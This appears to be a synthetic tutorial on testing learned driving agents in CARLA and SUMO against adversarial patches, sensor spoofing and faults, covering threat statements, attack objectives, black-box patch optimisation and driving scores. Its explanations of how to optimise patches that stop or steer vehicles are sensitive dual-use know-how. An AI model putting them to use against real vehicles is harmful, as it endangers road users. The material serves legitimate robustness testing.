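# Testing Learned Driving Systems Against Sensor Manipulation in CARLA and SUMO

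## Learned driving systems, sensor manipulation and the two simulators

A learned driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle using models trained on data, usually neural networks. These models misread some inputs that a human driver would find unremarkable, and a person who knows how a model works can produce such inputs on purpose, for instance by putting a printed pattern on a roadside wall. Cameras, radio links and computers also fail on their own. Two open-source simulators let researchers reproduce these conditions without a real vehicle. CARLA renders a street and simulates the readings of one vehicle's sensors. SUMO simulates thousands of vehicles moving through a road network but produces no sensor images.

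### One camera frame, from image to steering

The driving agent is the whole program that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and braking. A learned component is a part of the agent whose behaviour comes from training. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines nine open-source agents entered in the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in which agents drive set routes through simulated towns. All nine use camera images, and three also use LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Six have a network that predicts waypoints, the points on the road where the vehicle should be over the next few moments. Four, including one of those six, TCP, have a network that predicts the steering, throttle and brake values directly.

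In an agent that uses waypoints, the network receives each camera frame as a grid of red, green and blue values. It converts the grid into a list of waypoints (x₀, y₀), …, (xₙ, yₙ), with the vehicle at (0, 0) and the y-axis pointing forward. Wider spacing between the waypoints means a higher speed, and their direction gives an aim angle. For example, a waypoint 5 metres ahead and half a metre to the right gives an aim angle of arctan(0.5/5), or about 5.7 degrees to the right.

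Some agents then check this angle against the route. TCP and NEAT, two of the Leaderboard agents, compare the waypoints with the next GPS target on the route, and if the two point too far apart they discard the network's direction and steer towards the GPS target. A PID controller, a standard piece of control engineering with no learning in it, turns the resulting angle into a steering command. If e is the difference between the wanted and the present direction, the controller computes

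u = K_p·e + K_i·∫e dt + K_d·de/dt,

where the three terms respond to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change, and the engineer sets the constants K. The vehicle moves, the camera records the next frame from a slightly different place, and the process starts again.

### Modular and end-to-end agents

Driving agents differ in how much of this work a single network does. A modular agent divides it among separate programs. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a sensing layer that collects data, a perception layer that locates the vehicle and detects lanes, signs and other road users, and a decision layer that plans a path and sets speed and steering. An end-to-end agent combines perception and decision in one model. The paper's example is DAVE-2, a network that receives the image from a front-facing camera and outputs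 a steering angle.

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the simulator, compared a modular pipeline with two end-to-end models. One learned by imitation, copying recorded driving, and the other by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones.

An agent's design determines what an experimenter can inspect when testing an attack. A modular agent produces a list of detected objects, so the experimenter can see that a pedestrian has disappeared from it. An end-to-end network may output only a path or a steering value, so the experimenter has to infer why it changed. In practice the two designs overlap, because many agents called "end-to-end" still pass the network's output through a PID controller and hand-written rules.

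### Manipulations and faults

Sensor manipulation is any deliberate change to what a vehicle's sensors record or report. Some forms need no knowledge of the learned components. Deng and colleagues distinguish jamming, which overwhelms a sensor with noise, from spoofing, which feeds it a fake signal. Strong light aimed at a camera disrupts its automatic exposure and washes out the image. A fake laser pulse that reaches a LiDAR before the true reflection makes it calculate the wrong distance.

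An adversarial example exploits the model itself. The attacker takes an input x and looks for a change δ, within set limits, that makes the model M give a wrong output for x + δ. An optimisation algorithm usually does the search, scoring each candidate δ by how close M(x + δ) comes to the output the attacker wants and adjusting δ to improve the score. An adversarial patch is a form of this attack that can be used on a real street. The attacker confines the change to a printed or displayed surface, which has to work from every distance and angle at which an approaching camera records it.

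Accidental faults are errors that nobody causes on purpose, such as a camera repeating an old frame, a memory cell flipping a bit, or a message arriving late. Fault injection means introducing such errors deliberately to observe their effects. A fault and an attack can produce the same data, such as a black image, but they call for different tests. An attacker picks the moment and pattern that do the most harm, so a tester searches for the worst case. Accidental faults occur at some rate, so the tester also needs to know how often a given kind of fault does harm.

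### From a wrong output to a wrong manoeuvre

Much research on adversarial examples tests only the model, showing for example that a detector misses a sign or that a network predicts a left turn. Wong and colleagues also measured the effect on the vehicle's movement. They placed patches in a CARLA town to attack three driving agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, with full knowledge of each network's parameters but no control over the rest of the agent. Patches optimised to stop the vehicle, with a correction for the simulator's lighting, succeeded against all three agents.

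Patches meant to steer the vehicle failed at first, even though they changed the network's output as intended. On a straight road, TCP's aim angle swung left but the steering command did not follow. The patches pushed the vehicle out of its lane only after the experimenters switched off TCP's GPS rules. NEAT kept turning correctly in a bend even without its rules, which Wong and colleagues tentatively attribute to its PID controller. They also calculated that the GPS rules alone make a steering attack on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town. The rules replace the network's direction but do not override a command to stop, which fits the different results of the steering and stopping attacks. The case study covers three research agents at two locations, and Wong and colleagues know of no real vehicle that uses these agents. The study is good evidence that attacks on a model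 and attacks on a vehicle need to be measured separately, but weak evidence of how well any commercial system would resist them.

Small errors can also grow, and whether a test reveals this depends on its design. In an open-loop test, the agent receives recorded images, and its output does not affect the images that follow. In a closed-loop test, the agent drives, so each action changes what the sensors record next. If a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second points one degree off the lane's direction, an open-loop test shows a one-degree error in every frame, which looks trivial. When the agent is driving, the same error moves the vehicle sideways by about 17 centimetres a second, and after five seconds without correction it is almost 90 centimetres out of position. The camera then records the lane from an unusual position. A network trained on careful human driving has seen few such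 views, so its next prediction may be worse.

Agents with the same open-loop error rate can perform very differently in closed loop. Suppose an agent makes a fresh error with probability ε = 0.001 at each of T = 1,000 steps. An open-loop test will find εT = 1 error on average. If the vehicle never recovers from its first error in closed loop, step t is bad whenever an error has occurred at or before it, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Summed over all steps, the expected number of bad steps is about 368. An agent that returned to its lane at once would still average only one. Real agents fall somewhere between these two values, and the open-loop result does not show where.

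### Why the tests start in simulation

A closed-loop test needs surroundings that respond to the vehicle. A public road is a poor place to begin because a successful attack makes the vehicle brake without reason or leave its lane, which could endanger road users who have not agreed to take part. The CARLA documentation recommends the simulator for scenarios that would be "dangerous or impossible to stage on a real road".

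Cost and repetition are also reasons to test in simulation. Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019) had made stop signs and a T-shirt that misled an object detector, and they report in *Talk Proposal* that it took many rounds of designing, manufacturing and testing before a physical attack worked. When they copied the T-shirt pattern onto a CARLA pedestrian, the detector labelled the figure a bird with 98% confidence, but only from a limited set of camera positions. They then optimised a new pattern in the simulator that worked from a greater distance.

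Results from a real test vehicle also depend on one set of hardware and one course, which other laboratories can rarely rebuild. In a simulator, the experimenter can drive the same route in the same weather with the patch removed. A run without attack or fault is called the golden run, and it is the baseline for all later measurements. However, simulated sensors differ from real ones, so a simulated failure is a reason to investigate a vehicle but does not prove that the vehicle would fail.

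### What each simulator computes

CARLA is built on Unreal Engine, a video game engine. At each time step it moves the vehicles according to a physics model, renders the scene and produces the sensor readings. The agent returns steering, throttle and brake values, which the physics model turns into motion at the next step. The CARLA website lists several kinds of camera along with LiDAR, radar, satellite positioning, inertial sensors and V2X, the radio messages that vehicles exchange with each other and with roadside equipment. CARLA can also supply the ground truth for every frame, meaning the correct depth, object class and bounding box of what is in view, so an experimenter can check what a network missed. The CARLA Leaderboard calculates a driving score that combines how much of the route the agent completed with a penalty for its infractions.

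SUMO is a traffic simulator. In *SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility)*, Krajzewicz, Hertkorn and colleagues (2002) explained that they simulate traffic because it is too complex and chaotic for an exact model of its flow. SUMO is microscopic, meaning it treats each vehicle individually, and it updates each vehicle's position, speed and lane at every time step. A car-following rule sets the speed from the gap to the vehicle in front. Lane-changing rules determine when a vehicle changes lanes and when it slows to let another in.

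One of the car-following rules available in SUMO is the Intelligent Driver Model. In its usual form it sets the acceleration to

a = a_max · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²],

where v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s\* the gap the driver wants. When both vehicles travel at the same speed, s\* is a minimum distance plus v times a chosen time headway. Take a vehicle at 20 metres per second with v₀ = 30, a_max = 1, a minimum distance of 2 metres and a headway of 1.5 seconds. The wanted gap is 32 metres. If the real gap is 20 metres, the formula gives −1.8 metres per second squared, and the vehicle brakes.

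The same example shows how SUMO can represent sensor manipulation. If the experimenter enters a false gap of 40 metres, the formula gives +0.2 and the vehicle speeds up although it is already too close. The formula contains a distance and two speeds, but no image. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse SUMO* page lists the movements of vehicles, pedestrians and trains, traffic light schedules and emissions among the things SUMO simulates, but not cameras.

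An image attack can therefore run directly in CARLA. The experimenter places the patch on a surface in the scene, the simulated camera records it, and the experimenter observes how the agent responds. SUMO alone has no image to attack, so the experimenter has to decide in advance what the attack did to the vehicle, such as a false gap or a sudden stop, and enter that as an assumption. SUMO then calculates the effect on surrounding traffic, which can be a valuable result, but it cannot show whether the attack would have worked. Since CARLA 0.9.8, released in March 2020, researchers have also been able to link the two programs so that they share one traffic scene.

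### Origins and current versions

The CARLA team began work at the end of 2016 and made its first public release in November 2017 (CARLA, 2018). The current release, CARLA 1.0, runs on Unreal Engine 5.8 and includes 15 maps and 26 vehicles. It is unrelated to version 1.0 of the CARLA Leaderboard, which is several years older. For a time, the project maintained two lines of releases. Version 0.10.0, announced in December 2024, moved to Unreal Engine 5.5 (MattRoweEAIF, 2024, *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*), while version 0.9.16, from September 2025, still used Unreal Engine 4.26 (MattRoweEAIF, 2025, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*).

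Published experiments use older versions of CARLA than these releases. Wong and colleagues used version 0.9.10, from September 2020. In their test on TCP, a patch optimised without the lighting correction had no effect. A patch tuned to one version's rendering may well fail in another, so researchers need to rerun old experiments before applying the results to CARLA 1.0.

SUMO is the older program, started in 2001 by employees of the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The first open-source release followed in 2002, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Simulation of Urban MObility* page. SUMO became a project of the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software, in 2018, and Eclipse SUMO still lists DLR staff as its main developers. SUMO's *ChangeLog* gives 1.28.0, of 8 October 2026, as the latest numbered release. That release fixes a bug involving deadlocks and unsafe driving in the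 sublane model, which lets vehicles travel side by side within a lane. Near misses counted in that mode with an earlier version could be partly due to the bug.

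## Choosing the driving system, the attacker and the point of injection

Researchers usually write a driving agent for one version of CARLA, so choosing the system under test often determines the simulator version too. The choice also limits which manipulations are worth testing, since false LiDAR data cannot affect an agent that has no LiDAR. Before writing any code, the experimenter has to decide where the manipulation enters the system and what the attacker knows and wants.

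### Agents from the CARLA Leaderboard

The nine open-source agents in the inventory by Wong and colleagues date from 2019 to 2023. The table below lists each agent's inputs, other than camera images, and what its main network predicts. A route command is an instruction such as "turn right", and a GPS target is a point that the vehicle should pass on its route.

| Agent | Year | LiDAR | Route command | GPS target | Network output |
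|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | 2023 | yes | no | yes | waypoints |
| InterFuser | 2023 | yes | no | yes | waypoints |
| LAV | 2022 | yes | yes | yes | waypoints |
| TCP | 2022 | no | yes | yes | waypoints and control values |
| NEAT | 2021 | no | no | yes | waypoints |
| Rails | 2021 | no | yes | no | control values |
| LBC | 2020 | no | no | no | waypoints |
| IA | 2020 | no | yes | yes | control values |
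| CILRS | 2019 | no | yes | yes | control values |

An experiment with false GPS positions needs one of the seven agents that use GPS targets. Wong and colleagues chose TCP, NEAT and Rails for their patches because all three use cameras without LiDAR but differ in their outputs. A patch on a wall changes only the camera image. An agent with LiDAR still receives correct distances, so the result depends on how its network combines them with the image. *AD²* (2026) covers two such agents, Transfuser and InterFuser, using their developers' released trained models.

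Running these agents outside the competition takes considerable work because the Leaderboard's code attaches the sensors, translates the route, controls the clock and creates the traffic. Experimenters can set the number of other vehicles and pedestrians, but not where they start or where they go, which is a serious limit for tests that need a pedestrian to step out beside a patch. To remove this limit, *PCLA* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2025) introduced a Python framework that runs Leaderboard agents in any CARLA scene.

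The experimenter gives PCLA an agent's name, a route file, a vehicle and a connection to the simulator. PCLA attaches the sensors the agent expects and, on request, returns the agent's steering, throttle and brake values for one frame. The experimenter's program can record these values before applying them to the vehicle. Testing the same patch on another agent mostly means changing the agent's name.

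PCLA started with nine agents, four of them variants of NEAT, and had 41 by October 2026. The agents are not all independent designs. The *PCLA* project page, written when the collection held 36 agents, traces those 36 to 15 projects. It lists CARLA 0.9.16 as the tested version, so the agents may not run on CARLA 1.0.

Some agents in the collection are also unsuitable for testing sensor manipulation. *PCLA-Bridge* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2026) points out that PlanT, PlanT 2, CaRL and Roach rely on ground truth from the simulator, such as the vehicle's exact position. A patch in the street does not change that information.

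PCLA-Bridge runs the remaining agents without CARLA. The experimenter's program supplies the sensor data, so it can easily alter an image before the agent receives it. In trials with three other simulators, all eight agents tested produced control commands. However, NEAT, LBC and SimLingo each failed to move in one of the two scenes in AWSIM, a simulator built for the Autoware driving software. An attack cannot stop a vehicle that is already stationary, so the experimenter has to check that the vehicle moves in the golden run before testing any attack.

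### Newer end-to-end and vision-language models

Many newer end-to-end models connect to CARLA through Bench2Drive, a benchmark that uses CARLA 0.9.15. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) describes the benchmark's 220 test routes, each about 150 metres long. Every route contains one safety-critical situation, and according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), the models were trained in the same towns used for testing. Short routes reduce the computing time needed for repeated runs, but they leave little distance to observe whether a vehicle recovers from an attack.

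Bench2Drive also supplies a controller that turns waypoints into steering, and this controller can hide the model's behaviour. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the controller calculates one angle from the model's waypoints and another towards the next target point on the route. It discards the model's angle whenever the angle to the target point is smaller or the tracking error is large. In some scenarios this happened in more than half of all frames.

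Two well-known models, UniAD and VAD, drove ten routes again with the rule switched off. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. A simple program that ignored the sensors, drove at 5 metres per second and steered towards the target points scored 48.57. Ten routes are a small sample, but the fall in UniAD's score is large.

A patch could therefore change UniAD's waypoints without changing the vehicle's path, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that UniAD resists the attack. TCP has a similar GPS rule, but its developers submitted it as part of the agent. The Bench2Drive rule belongs to the test equipment, so an experimenter should report the results of steering attacks with the rule on and with it off.

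Vision-language models take images and text as input and often answer in text, so they need an extra step to turn their answers into steering. *Bench2ADVLM* (2025) was an early closed-loop benchmark for such models. *Bench2Drive-VL* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2026) provides a common interface that connects these models to Bench2Drive. At set intervals, the model receives sensor data and answers a series of questions, including which action to take. A separate module converts the chosen action into control signals.

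The interval between a driving system's decisions matters when a manipulation is brief. *DriveHierarchy* (2026), which uses CARLA and SUMO together, applies four decisions per second, so a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second covers 2.5 metres between decisions. Some of the adapters in *Language2Drive* (2026) record a model call only every 20 CARLA frames. A false image that lasts one frame and falls between two calls never reaches the model.

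The adapter and the wording of the instructions are part of the system under test. *Language2Drive* counts the conversion of instructions into a model's own command format as part of each tested system. In *DrivingBench* (2026), vision-language models drove a real Toyota Corolla, and the framing of the task affected whether some models would drive at all.

In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) selected three of more than 20 vision-language driving systems to compare under attack: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. They wanted camera-only models with public code and different designs. They counted an attack as successful in each frame where the model recommended the unsafe action, which does not show whether a vehicle following the recommendation would have crashed.

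### openpilot, Apollo and Autoware

Some experimenters prefer software used in real vehicles, such as openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that steers and controls speed in ordinary cars while a driver supervises. *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, by Chi, Msahli and colleagues, names openpilot and Baidu's Apollo as common choices for attack experiments. Researchers have also injected faults into openpilot. A test of openpilot needs an assumption about how the driver reacts, because a driver who brakes in time can prevent the harm.

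Apollo and Autoware are full stacks, or complete sets of programs for driving a vehicle. Both are modular, so the experimenter can trace an error from module to module and see where it stops. However, Wong and colleagues note that researchers using these platforms must assemble their own vehicle, hardware and modules. Each earlier security study therefore used a custom system and custom scenarios, which makes the results hard to compare. PCLA-Bridge cannot simplify this assembly for Autoware, because Autoware does not work as a single function that takes in sensor data and returns control values.

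Research agents are better for comparing designs, for example to find out whether GPS rules protect against steering attacks, because several agents can drive the same street past the same patch with little extra effort. A full stack is better for testing whether a particular attack would work against software intended for real vehicles, but the simulated vehicle still has to match the real one. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which many attacks on models caused no failure of the vehicle, mainly because the attacks' designers had ignored physical properties such as acceleration limits, steering rates and the position of the sensors.

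### Where the manipulation enters

The injection point is the place between the street and the vehicle's controls where the manipulation or fault enters. The same bad image can come from a pattern on a wall, a light aimed at the lens or a changed file in the vehicle's computer, but an attacker needs very different access for each.

| Injection point | Access the attacker needs | What the simulator must reproduce | What the test cannot show |
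|---|---|---|---|
| Scene, such as a patch or painted line | A surface or object on the vehicle's route | Lighting, viewing angle, distance and camera resolution | Whether the real object keeps its colours and stays in place |
| Physical sensor signal, such as light or a false laser pulse | Equipment within range of the sensor, often with precise aim and timing | The sensor's response to the signal, or a measured approximation of it | Whether an attacker could keep the signal on a moving vehicle |
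| Digitised data, such as image pixels or a GPS position | Access to the vehicle's computer or internal network | The format and timing of the data | How the attacker got in, and whether real security checks would reject the data |
| V2X message | A radio in range and, where receivers check signatures, valid credentials | Message content, delay and loss, and how the receiver uses the message | Whether security checks missing from the simulation would block the message |
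| Model internals, such as stored weights | Write access to the model's files, memory or training data | The altered model, running in the unaltered scene | How likely such access or such a hardware fault is |

Injecting at the scene tests the most steps at once, because the camera, the network and the controller all have to respond as the attacker hopes. If the attack fails, the experimenter may not know which step stopped it. Altering the digitised data gives exact control over what the network receives, but does not test how an attacker would produce the alteration. If an experimenter overwrites part of each image with white pixels and the vehicle stops, the result shows that the agent handles a washed-out image badly, but not that a real lamp would wash out the image in that way.

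The point of injection also affects whether the experimenter can call the result a system-level attack. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define such an attack as one that manipulates the vehicle's environment to make the whole system fail. By that definition, changing pixels in software does not count, even if the vehicle crashes. Such a test can still be a useful first step, since it is easy to run and can rule out manipulations that the agent ignores.

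None of the nine agents in the inventory takes V2X messages as input, so a false message would have no effect on them. To test false messages, the experimenter needs a vehicle function that uses V2X, such as one that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead using the speed that vehicle reports.

An attacker can change a model's internals during or after training. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds malicious examples to the training data so that a chosen trigger later causes a wrong output. To test this, the experimenter has to retrain the model, which takes far more computation than changing a few stored weights in a finished one.

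### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker has access to the model's internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Chi and colleagues consider black-box conditions typical for commercial vehicles, whose manufacturers keep their networks confidential. They also assume the attacker can identify the vehicle, look up its sensors and practise on an open-source model that performs the same task.

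White-box tests are still worth running because they come closer to the worst case. If an attacker with full knowledge of the network cannot change how the vehicle drives, one with less knowledge will probably fail too. This holds only if the experimenter has optimised the attack properly, and even a simple mistake, such as ignoring the simulator's lighting, can make a network look safer than it is.

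The attacker's goal determines what the optimisation minimises. For a network that predicts waypoints, Wong and colleagues expressed the goal of stopping the vehicle as

A = Σ(xᵢ² + yᵢ²),

which reaches zero when every waypoint lies at the vehicle's own position. For steering a vehicle whose network predicts control values, they used

A = δ(v − v\*)² + ε(s − s\*)²,

where v and s are the speed and steering angle, v\* and s\* are the values the attacker wants, and δ and ε set the importance of each. An attacker who only wants general disruption has no such target, and any collision or lane departure counts as a success. Agents also make mistakes without an attack, so the experimenter has to subtract the failures that occur in golden runs.

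A complete threat statement combines these choices. The following example is close to the stopping attack by Wong and colleagues:

> The system under test is the TCP agent in CARLA 0.9.10, with its GPS rules and PID controller switched on. The attacker wants the vehicle to stop on a straight road and has the parameters of TCP's image network, but no access to the rest of the agent. They can place one printed patch on the road before the vehicle arrives, but cannot change it afterwards or alter GPS or other sensor data. Nobody is in the vehicle to notice the patch. The attack succeeds if the vehicle fails to complete a route that it completes in the golden run.

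Now suppose the attacker does not have the network's parameters but can submit images and read the predicted waypoints. The street, the patch's position and the test for success stay the same, but the search for the pattern changes. The optimisation algorithm can no longer use the parameters to calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect A, so it has to estimate this by trial and error.

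Fernandez and colleagues used such a method, known as natural evolution strategies. In each round the algorithm takes the current patch θ, generates N random patterns εᵢ, and tries adding and subtracting a small amount σ of each. It then estimates the direction of change as

g = (1/Nσ) · Σ[J(θ + σεᵢ) − J(θ − σεᵢ)] · εᵢ,

where J is the score that the attacker wants to reduce, and moves the patch a small step in the direction −g. With 20 patterns, two trials for each and 150 rounds, they put the cost at about 6,000 queries per patch. They also averaged each trial over five random variations in position, brightness and contrast. If every variation needs its own query, the total is 30,000.

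The black-box experiment therefore needs a limit on the number of queries and a justification for assuming that a real attacker could make that many. If the attacker cannot query the system at all, the experimenter has to optimise the patch on another agent, such as NEAT, and then test it on TCP. A failure would show only that this patch did not transfer to TCP.

Other changes affect the simulated street. If the attacker uses a screen instead of a printed patch, the pattern can change as the vehicle approaches. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues mention DeepManeuver, an attack that uses the vehicle's steering angle and speed to calculate the next image on a billboard. The experimenter then has to explain how a roadside attacker would obtain those values in time. If a driver is supervising, the patch also has to look unremarkable, and the simulation has to include the driver's reaction time.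 At 10 metres per second, a driver who takes two seconds to respond travels 20 metres before braking.

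## Setting up a CARLA run and scoring the driving

After writing the threat statement, the experimenter runs the same route at least twice, once as the golden run and once with the manipulation, and keeps everything else the same. CARLA has a server that runs the simulation and a client, usually a Python program, that requests sensor data from the server and sends back the agent's commands.

### Preparing the golden run

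The Leaderboard version determines which simulator version to install. CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 1.0* specifies CARLA 0.9.10.1, and its *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1* specifies a package based on 0.9.14. The command that starts the server sets the rendering quality, which should stay the same in every run because it affects light and shadow, and therefore the colours a camera records from a patch.

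A route file gives the start point, the end point and the weather. In version 2.1 it also lists the traffic situations along the way, which version 1.0 keeps in a separate file. The route needs a suitable place for the manipulation and enough road after it to show whether the vehicle recovers.

The agent lists its sensors in a function called `sensors`, which gives the type, position and settings of each. The camera in CARLA's example sits 0.7 metres forward of the vehicle's origin and 1.6 metres up, with a 100-degree field of view and a 300 by 200 pixel image. An experimenter who optimises a patch outside the Leaderboard has to copy these values, since a camera in another position records the patch at a different size and angle. A program called the Traffic Manager moves the other vehicles and accepts a random seed, a number that lets the experimenter repeat its random choices.

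The golden run then shows how well the agent drives undisturbed. Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022), in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, tested the agent LBC in four combinations of town and route, with 30 golden runs each. LBC completed 96 of the 120 runs, collided in 19 and ran out of time in five. It completed 26 to 28 runs in each of three combinations, but only 15 on a route with several turns in Town02.

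### Synchronous mode and slow attacks

By default, CARLA runs in asynchronous mode, so the server computes each step as fast as it can without waiting for the client. If the agent is slow, the vehicle keeps moving while the agent processes an old image, so the result depends on the computer's speed. According to CARLA's documentation, a client with many sensors cannot know in this mode whether their readings come from the same moment.

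In synchronous mode, the server waits for the client to send a message called a tick before it computes the next step. The experimenter also fixes the length of each step. The experiments in *AD²* used steps of 0.05 seconds, or 20 per simulated second, and the simulator waited for the agent's response at each one. The example code in CARLA's *Traffic manager* documentation uses the same step length and also switches the Traffic Manager to synchronous mode. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* warns against steps longer than 0.1 seconds, because the physics then no longer keeps pace with the simulated clock. Only one program should send ticks, because every tick advances the simulation by one step.

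Synchronous mode pauses the simulation while an attack computes. If an attack needs two seconds to alter each image, the vehicle stands still for those two seconds, and the agent receives the altered image at the same simulated time the camera recorded the original. On a road, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second would cover 20 metres in that time, and its camera would record another 40 frames. In the simulator, the delay only makes the experimenter wait, about 40 minutes for one minute of driving.

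The experimenter can put the delay back. If the computation takes c seconds and a step lasts Δt, a manipulation calculated from frame t should reach the agent no earlier than frame t + k, where

k = c/Δt, rounded up.

For c = 0.3 seconds and Δt = 0.05 seconds, k is 6. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle moves 3 metres in those 6 steps, so the pattern may no longer fit the image. A printed patch needs no such correction because the attacker calculates it in advance.

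Synchronous mode hides the agent's own computing time in the same way. A large vision-language model that needs a second per image appears to react immediately unless the experimenter delays its commands as well.

### Where the program intercepts sensor data

At each step, the Leaderboard calls the agent's `run_step` function. It passes in the time and a dictionary, which holds each sensor's reading under the sensor's name, and receives steering, throttle and brake values in return. The simplest place to manipulate the data is just before this call:

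```
start the server; load town, route and weather
set synchronous mode with a time step of 0.05 s
start traffic with a fixed seed
attach the sensors and load the agent

repeat until the route ends:
    tick the server
    clean = sensor readings for this frame
    data  = copy of clean
    if the attack is on:
        data[camera] = manipulate(clean[camera])   # interception
    control = agent.run_step(data, time)
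    log clean, data, waypoints, control and vehicle state
    apply control to the vehicle
```

For the golden run, the experimenter switches the attack off and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. The line of code that applies the attack can alter a LiDAR scan, a GPS position or the measured speed. To test a patch in the street, the experimenter adds it to the scene before the first tick and doesn't need to intercept any sensor data.

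Piazzesi and colleagues intercepted the image later, inside `run_step`, just before it reached the network. They added two lines of code, one to generate the altered image with an existing attack library and one to convert it into the number format the network expects. The library passed only an image to the network, but their version of LBC also needed the vehicle's speed and a route command, so the program crashed. They fixed this by changing the network's code to read the speed and command from global variables.

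The two places can give different results. Some agents crop or shrink the image inside `run_step`, which can remove part of a manipulation or blur it. An attack placed after this processing avoids the problem but assumes deeper access to the vehicle's computer. In PCLA, the framework by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, the function that returns the agent's commands takes no sensor data as an argument, so the experimenter has to intercept the data inside the framework or the agent. Wherever the data is intercepted, saving a few images as they enter the network is a useful check that the manipulation arrived intact.

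### The driving score

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* defines three measures for each route. Route completion R is the percentage of the route's length that the agent has driven. The infraction penalty P starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a coefficient:

P = ∏ pⱼ^nⱼ,

where pⱼ is the coefficient for infractions of type j and nⱼ is their number. The driving score is

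DS = R × P.

The coefficients are 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. An agent that completes 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6. Distance driven off the road adds nothing to the score.

The Leaderboard ends a route early if the vehicle strays more than 30 metres from it, takes too long, or remains blocked for 180 simulated seconds. A collision does not end the route, so a vehicle can have many collisions on one route. Piazzesi and colleagues instead stopped each run at the first collision because they prioritised safety over distance, so their collision counts cannot be compared with the Leaderboard's.

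When a run covers several routes, the Leaderboard averages each measure separately. Suppose an agent completes one route but hits a pedestrian, then drives half of another without an infraction. It scores 50 on both, so its average driving score is 50. Multiplying its average completion of 75% by its average penalty of 0.75 would wrongly give 56.25.

### Scoring in later versions

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* kept the multiplication and added three infractions. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaced the formula for the penalty with

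P = 1/(1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where a higher coefficient cⱼ means a more serious infraction.

| Infraction | 1.0 (multiplies P) | 2.0 (multiplies P) | 2.1 (adds to the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Red light | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Stop sign | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
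| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | none | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Exceeding the time limit of a traffic situation | none | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | none | up to 0.70 | up to 0.40 |

The agent that scored 33.6 in version 1.0 scores 80/(1 + 0.7 + 0.4), or about 38.1, in version 2.1. CARLA advises against comparing results from versions 2.0 and 2.1, and the same caution applies to version 1.0. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless the Leaderboard version is given. Even when the version is known, it is useful to check P by recalculating it from the infractions listed in the results file. The sample file in CARLA's guides shows a single red light with a penalty of 0.8, which does not match any of the three versions.

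CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 because participants had found they could score higher by ending a route early. In version 1.0, an agent that hits four vehicles evenly spaced along the route scores 50 × 0.6² = 18 if it stops halfway, but 100 × 0.6⁴, or about 13, if it finishes. In version 2.1, the same agent scores about 20.8 if it stops halfway and about 26.3 if it finishes.

CARLA's developers expected the change to make early stopping pointless, but it does so only when infractions are spread fairly evenly along the route. Suppose an agent drives the first half of a route without infractions and hits two vehicles in the second half. It scores 41.7 in version 2.1. A patch that permanently stops the vehicle at the halfway point would raise the score to 50, even though the attack succeeded.

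### What the driving score hides

A vehicle that never moves and one that crashes repeatedly can both score close to zero. *AD²* reports both outcomes for the same agent, Transfuser, on the same 1,130-metre route. Under one attack, the vehicle covered about three metres and then remained blocked. It committed no infractions and scored 0.26. Under another, it drove 64.8% of the route, with 11 collisions and three red lights, and scored 0.13. The scores are almost the same even though a passenger would be far safer in the blocked vehicle, so R, P and the list of infractions have to be reported separately.

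A low score in the golden run can make an attack appear to improve the driving. InterFuser, the other agent in the experiment, scored only 74.24 without any attack because it drove slowly, made unnecessary stops and ran out of time. In several attacked runs it finished the route, and in some it scored 100. The results file records why each route ended, so the experimenter can separate timeouts from failures that endanger people.

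A longer route also lowers the score for equally bad driving. If a vehicle hits another vehicle once per kilometre, P in version 1.0 is 0.36 after two kilometres and about 0.006 after ten. The public test routes average about 2.3 kilometres in version 1.0 and 10.3 in version 2.1. The Leaderboard also reports infractions per kilometre, which are suitable for comparing driving on routes of different lengths.

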